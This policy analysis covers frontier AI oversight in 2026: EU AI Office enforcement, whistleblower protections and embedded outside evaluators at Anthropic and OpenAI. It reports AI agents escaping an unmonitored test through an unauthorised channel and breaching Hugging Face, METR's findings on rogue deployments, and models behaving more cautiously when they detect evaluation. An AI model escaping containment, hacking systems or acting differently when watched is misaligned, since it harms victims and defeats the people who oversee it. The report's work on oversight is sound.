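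The code of practice partly makes up for this. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and decide who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

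### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

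*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies had hacked other firms. It cites an October Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so this isn't much evidence of weakness.

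Constantin also reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which could exempt the research prototype that caused most of the July damage. But it also requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, so the Commission could argue that a company with models on the European market must control how it develops them. If that argument fails, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the kind of activity that caused the breach.

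The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, in which its staff and a company's engineers review the company's methods together. This is sensible for a small office that needs the companies' help to understand their models. But much of the supervision then happens out of public view, so outsiders cannot easily tell a productive discussion from a lenient one.

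### Confidential reporting to government

There is a good case for keeping some reports private. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers would share different information with different audiences. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors were employed there, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would govern.

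Only government would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models and its planned training runs. Government, other developers and selected independent experts would learn about risks, accidents and safeguards. For example, a report to other developers about a dangerous use of a model would describe what happened but leave out the model's design and training data. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own.

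The reporting system that Kolt and colleagues propose covers near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. Under it, OpenAI would have reported in May or June that its agents had reached the internet during a test. Other developers could then have checked their own test environments, and officials could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem. Developers would also describe their internal governance, including times when their procedures failed or they did not use them, such as OpenAI's unmonitored tests.

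The main objection to requiring companies to report bad results is that it gives them a reason not to look for any. A developer that never tests whether its agents can escape has no escape to report and no test result that can be quoted against it in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest protecting companies from some legal liability for what they report. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but they do not protect a developer from being sued over a mistake it admits to the state.

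If such protection were too broad, a company could report a reckless test and escape the consequences, and a victim such as Hugging Face might have no claim. A narrower rule could bar people from using the report itself as evidence but still let them sue over the accident. It would work best together with a duty to run certain tests, so that a company could not skip them to avoid finding problems.

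Confidential reporting also depends on the officials who read the reports. Kolt and colleagues want these officials to have good security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. California's emergency office may have good security, but SB 53 gives it very little authority. The public would see only summaries, such as the anonymised annual reports the states must produce, so it would struggle to tell whether officials had ignored a warning. Another body with access, such as a legislative committee or a state auditor, could check a sample of the reports and what officials did about them.

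### How far the duties reach

The duties that cover only the model are mostly the oldest kind. Developers in all three states must publish a model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments when they release it. The AI Act's rules on technical documentation and testing, and the AI Office's power to evaluate a model, also mainly concern what the model can do.

Several other duties apply to conduct inside the company. A state can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules on internal use, and an Illinois auditor can report that the head of safety has no real power to stop a test. The quarterly summaries cover models the public does not know about. In Europe, officials can request records of how a company assessed a risk if they need them to check compliance.

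The laws barely address incentives. New York and Illinois require developers to name their major owners, but a listed company has to name only owners that hold at least half of the company. Anthropic, now listed, would not have to name Amazon or Google unless one of them held that large a stake. None of the state laws requires a developer to reveal its launch targets, its contracts with cloud suppliers or how it pays the people who approve a release.

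The European code of practice comes closest to regulating incentives. Signatories promise to encourage a healthy attitude to risk. According to the code, one sign of this is that staff who assess risks have enough independence and have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The AI Office could use this to ask whether a safety manager's bonus depends on a launch date. It would have a weaker basis for asking the same about the chief executive, whose pay probably matters more.

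## How can employees report problems, and what protects them?

A developer's employees could often answer questions about pay and pressure without an investigation. They know when a manager shortens a test to meet a launch date, or when a researcher objects and is overruled. Neither event would normally appear in a system card. Much of what outsiders know about the warnings inside OpenAI before the July breach comes from company emails that reached The New York Times. But an employee who passes on such information may lose their job, their career in a small industry, and a large shareholding.

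### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, according to a report by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

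Sam Altman responded to Piper's May 2024 report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A company may never need to carry out a threat to take back equity, because people who keep quiet don't find out whether it was serious.

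On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promises not to criticize it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Ordinary duties of confidentiality remained, so those it released could call OpenAI careless but often couldn't reveal the evidence.

### The "right to warn" letter

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The group argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

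They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- The company will not ban or punish criticism about risks.
- Staff will have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

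The signatories accepted much of the objection that employees might leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details. They agreed that staff should start with the anonymous process wherever an adequate one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

One of them, Saunders (2024), told a US Senate committee that September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions by themselves. He wanted an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency.

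### Three sets of rules

Lawmakers have since taken up parts of the letter. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's rules, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill the US Congress has not passed.

| | California SB 53 | European Union | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees if they report a violation of law | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
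| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Whom they can tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Employer, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues |
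| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Compensation and temporary court orders, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

### California

SB 53 made safety frameworks binding and banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee can now report either kind of violation to the authorities with legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's main success in protecting whistleblowers. A company that weakens its framework therefore also reduces what its employees can safely report.

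When no law has been broken, only "covered" employees have protection, and it is unclear who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

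Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. They must update the person who filed the report every month and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. In a small team, managers may still guess who complained. Quarterly reporting can also be too slow for this industry. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel in late May, the directors might not have heard until after the July breach.

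### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit to firing someone for speaking up, and several disputes in 2026 have been about why an employee was dismissed. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October led to a similar dispute.

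SB 53 helps employees who are dismissed after reporting a problem by shifting the burden of proof to the company. The employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then provide "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence, according to the text in AGORA.

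But this help depends on whom the employee told. OpenAI's complaint against the three researchers was partly about their work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). SB 53 does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom employees may report. A researcher who gave an outside evaluator accurate evidence of a serious danger could therefore lose a case that they would have won by sending the same evidence to the attorney general.

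State officials can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. That is a trivial sum for a large developer, and a lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat.

### The European Union

In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel where people with a professional connection to an AI provider can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation for these reports did not begin until 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

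The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states put into effect through their own laws, is more protective than California's rules in several ways. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers for it, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify what it did. The directive also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which California's rules do not. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this matters around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

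The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, usually three months. People who must reveal a trade secret to expose a breach are not liable for doing so if they follow the directive's rules.

The main weakness for frontier AI is that an engineer in San Francisco, for example, can use the AI Office's channel but would probably struggle to rely on European employment protection if an American employer fired them.

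### The proposed US Act

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If the original bill hasn't passed by the time a new Congress takes over in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

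Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first, so OpenAI's old exit agreements could not have stopped a former employee from warning Congress. But the bill doesn't protect statements to the public, so it would not have guaranteed Kokotajlo the right to criticize OpenAI in a newspaper.

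### A reckless decision that breaks no rule

Suppose a manager at an AI company turns off the monitoring of a hacking test for a week because it slows the test down. The company's safety framework doesn't cover monitoring of internal tests, and no law clearly forbids the decision. A researcher thinks the AI agents being tested might escape and do several million dollars of damage. The manager overrules her, and she writes to California's attorney general.

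California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect her, because she is not reporting a violation. SB 53 doesn't either, since she expects far less than $1 billion of damage. If she had good reason to fear a billion-dollar cyberattack, SB 53 would protect her as long as she was a "covered" employee. The attorney general might still be unable to help, because SB 53 gives him no clear power to intervene when a company has broken no law.

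She might do better in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. The federal bill uses a similar test. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe before employees can rely on that wording in other federal laws. A judge might still doubt that damage to another company's servers endangers the public.

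In Europe, the result would depend on whether the unmonitored test breached the provider's duty to reduce systemic risks. That duty may not cover research before a model goes on the market. This uncertainty could help the researcher, because the directive requires only that she have reasonable grounds to believe she is reporting a breach.

A decision that seems lawful when a company makes it may also turn out to be unlawful. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to speak up in May had no precedent for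 treating such a test as a violation. If the state wins, employees who report a similar test will find it easier to argue that they reasonably suspected one.

### Secrets and mistakes

Employers have good reasons to worry about wider protection. An employee who is angry about a promotion could give valuable research to a journalist who is friends with a competitor and call it a warning. Publishing details of a model's biological abilities could be dangerous even if the employee's concern was justified.

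Confidential reports to officials avoid most of this harm. A researcher can usually explain that a company skipped a biological weapons test without describing the weapon. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but that protection doesn't cover reports of decisions that are reckless but lawful. A new law that protects reports about danger should also protect the disclosure of confidential evidence needed to support them.

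Employees will sometimes be wrong. The researcher in the example might not know that another team had disconnected the test from the internet. All three sets of rules therefore protect people who had reasonable grounds for their belief, even if it proves mistaken. The risk of mistakes is also a reason to prefer official channels, provided that somebody there reads the reports and can act on them. An official can check a report by asking the company a few questions, whereas a mistaken accusation in the press could drive away customers before anybody has checked it.

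### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

The best-known evidence on how much employees reveal comes from finance. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 in US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They worked out who had brought each fraud to light:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
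| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% |

Employees revealed more of the frauds than any other group, but about four-fifths came to light in other ways, including through stock analysts. (These figures come from the working paper, and the shares in the version published in 2010 differ slightly.) People whose job was to look for fraud found only 35 per cent of cases before Congress tightened the rules on auditing and accounting in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards. So it may be worth strengthening official watchdogs as well as protecting employees.

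The exact shares probably don't carry over to AI. The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered, and employees may be better or worse at revealing the others. Frontier AI also has few experienced regulators and auditors, so employees might account for a larger share of discoveries. But fraud is plainly illegal and usually leaves traces in the accounts, while a careless test may break no law and leave no trace outside the company. An employee who reports a careless test has to persuade others that something bad might happen, which is harder than showing that money is missing.

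The study is more useful on what happens to whistleblowers. In the published version, 82 per cent of named employee whistleblowers said that they had been fired, quit under pressure or been given significantly different duties. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) explains that employees generally seemed to lose by coming forward, except where they could sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards led to more discoveries without more frivolous suits, and wanted to extend them to other kinds of corporate fraud.

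A reward for whistleblowers would have to be large to counter the loyalty of AI staff who own shares, since a report that delays a share sale could cost them and their colleagues millions. If California paid whistleblowers 30 per cent of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, they would get $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked. The same percentage of a European fine could be worth much more, but the AI Act offers no reward.

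Since Anthropic sold shares to the public, US securities law has protected employees who report that the company misled investors. If their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. An employee who knows that a safety claim in the prospectus is false therefore has a financial reason to report it, but an employee who knows only that a test was reckless may not.

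## What access do outside evaluators need, and what have developers granted?

Outside evaluators with access to a developer can ask openly about a reckless test, while employees who know about it may risk their careers by telling anyone. The European AI Office can demand access to models, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois will be able to see company documents. Other evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to give. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, records and staff.

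### What each kind of access can reveal

Outside testers used to work mainly with models nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported this kind of testing since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups assessed skills such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July breach. It gave three reasons why late testing is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

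The table lists six kinds of access, with the July breach as an example.

| Access to | What an evaluator can find out | What it could have revealed about the July breach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How a model behaves for customers | Very little, since customers never had the research prototype |
| Unreleased models | What the company's strongest models can do and tend to do | The prototype's readiness to attack the systems around it |
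| Training records | Which behaviour the company rewarded | Rewards for cheating |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the company followed its own rules | Tests running without monitors, and the alert of 27 June |
| Staff | Who knew what, and why they made a decision | That the leaders of the July response didn't know about the unauthorised channel |
| The board | Whether directors heard about a problem and acted | Whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the events of May and June |

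Documents are of limited use without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* That comparison is exaggerated, because evaluators can also use logs to check what people say in interviews. But an evaluator who doesn't know that an unauthorised channel exists won't know which log to open, and an engineer might mention the channel early in an interview.

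An embedded evaluator using a company account might see slightly better behaviour from a model than a customer would. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer ones no longer do.

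Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no indication that it is being observed, which would require records of ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that sampling does not let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both points seem right to me, which is a reason to give evaluators both records of past use and a model they can experiment on.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much the evaluator relied on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

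At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. The paper describes this as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess the company's risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

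If a developer says that it monitors all its internal tests, an AAL-1 auditor might read a description of the monitoring software and try it on some examples. An AAL-2 auditor might compare a list of recent tests with the monitoring logs, then ask staff about any gaps. These checks would probably have exposed OpenAI's unmonitored evaluations. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that nobody had forged the logs or left a test off the list.

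Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want auditors to examine governance records and how a company divides its computing power, as well as its models and training. Auditors could learn something about a company's incentives from these records. For example, they might find that a company that calls safety its priority gives its safety team very little computing power.

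They also want each conclusion to have an expiry condition, because a small change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days. For example, a finding that a test environment is secure might lapse when the company runs a stronger model there.

The paper has 48 authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could expect to get some of the work if companies adopted its recommendations, so they have an interest in promoting audits. But sceptics can also use the levels, by asking which one a reassuring report reached.

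### METR's pilot with four companies

METR already had some inside access to Anthropic in 2025. It reviewed one of the company's risk reports that October, using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

METR then tried something similar with four developers. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and a public one about all four.

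METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust in the following months.

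METR published this warning in May, the month in which OpenAI's staff first saw agents using their unauthorised channel. In July, agents escaped from a test that people had started, so the incident was not quite a rogue deployment. Still, METR had identified roughly the right danger by looking at companies' internal use of AI. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot but went on running tests without monitors, so the access helped outsiders understand the risk without preventing the accident.

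METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies could not veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements.

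Companies could withdraw without public notice, which limits what readers can infer from the four that stayed. A company with something to hide could have joined, seen where the questions were leading and left. Voluntary disclosure has the same problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or no results.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices, though it stood by its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is normal editing, but the high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying because readers can't check whether METR accepted redactions it should have contested.

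### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July breach, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigators knew that something had gone wrong and could look for the cause, unlike evaluators in a scheduled assessment. METR had published its views on such investigations on 28 July, including what access they might require and how investigators should share their findings. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September.

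The investigation produced an unusual amount of public evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the investigators explained their methods but did not share their code or prompts. She thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could, even though she had worked on the report.

Cotra argues more broadly that people are too quick to talk about "verifying" safety, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to prove or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival developers could then copy what works, scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company.

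Her argument is strongest for questions about how models behave. But whether OpenAI ran a monitor on a particular test is a yes-or-no question that an evaluator with the logs could answer now. The investigation by METR and Redwood focused on the agents rather than the managers. Until emails reached The New York Times, the public depended on OpenAI's own account of the decisions its staff made in May and June.

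### The pledges of September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Miles Brundage's research institute, published a letter about what such arrangements would need. Its dozens of signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

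According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

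Access to the board matters because evaluators without it will take complaints to the managers they are evaluating. In July, board access might also have gotten information to people who lacked it. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly report, but it means more people know the company's secrets.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

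Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement on the grounds that evaluators can read sensitive information in confidence and then share evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts on frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose experience as a victim of escaped AI agents might make it a usefully skeptical evaluator.

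Anthropic kept the right to redact some information. Amodei wrote in his September essay that this covered security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, and that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. However, one sentence can be both proprietary and unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

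Developers have reason to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May they tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers should reduce this risk, since fewer secrets would leave the developer's systems. But it also lets the developer watch what evaluators read, which could discourage staff from showing them anything awkward.

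### METR's estimate of research acceleration

METR's most important work at Anthropic so far began before that announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also had employee surveys and performance data on unreleased models. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to those models.

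METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this gap may arise because Anthropic's figures understate its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

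METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right, so progress on messier work could be slower.

METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power, the obvious alternative, did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. An outsider testing Anthropic's public models could have roughly estimated the speed-up itself, but estimating AI's share required company records. Even with those records, METR called its guess substantially uncertain.

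Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from showing readers most of the evidence that had persuaded it, although METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

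A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. A week later, the company's head of UK and Ireland replied that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

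So METR, a non-profit that Anthropic chose, has seen evidence that an elected committee has not. This is defensible, since METR's staff can interpret the data and a parliamentary committee may be more likely to leak it. But Anthropic also decided whom to trust. The contrast with the Hugging Face report suggests that evaluators can publish more about an accident than about the research that gives a company its commercial advantage. That research is also where AI-driven acceleration would happen.

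### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer.
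- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for what it does.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

These are good subjects. Three of the four concern training or internal use, where the July breach began. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert controls, which testing a finished product cannot settle.

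OpenAI is giving Transluce much narrower access than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce will work with a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and must approve each staff member Transluce sends.

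Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about their work with an outside evaluation organisation. Whatever the facts of that dispute, employees worried about their jobs are unlikely to approach Apollo if OpenAI will hear about it.

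Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, but it seriously hinders the study of motives, because a company would rarely confirm that a manager had felt pressure to skip a test. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

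An even tighter restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research prototype that caused most of the damage in July was such a model. If Transluce found a similar one behaving dangerously, it would have to leave that out of the public report. The unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes. Transluce can also take complaints directly to that committee, so OpenAI has partly met the Forum's condition on access to the board.

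OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

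Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. That comparison seems fair, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Such work could make models safer without outsiders learning much about the company.

### How the arrangements compare

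| Arrangement | Period | What evaluators can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Strongest internal models and their raw reasoning; private information on AI use and monitoring | Each company could redact private facts about itself, or withdraw quietly |
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can redact sensitive information but cannot veto a report |
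| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; staff statements need confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | No results about internal-only models; OpenAI can request other redactions |

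METR took no money from Anthropic for its study of acceleration, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, so direct payment is not the main problem in these arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI do supply free computing for the work, which is a smaller but still valuable benefit.

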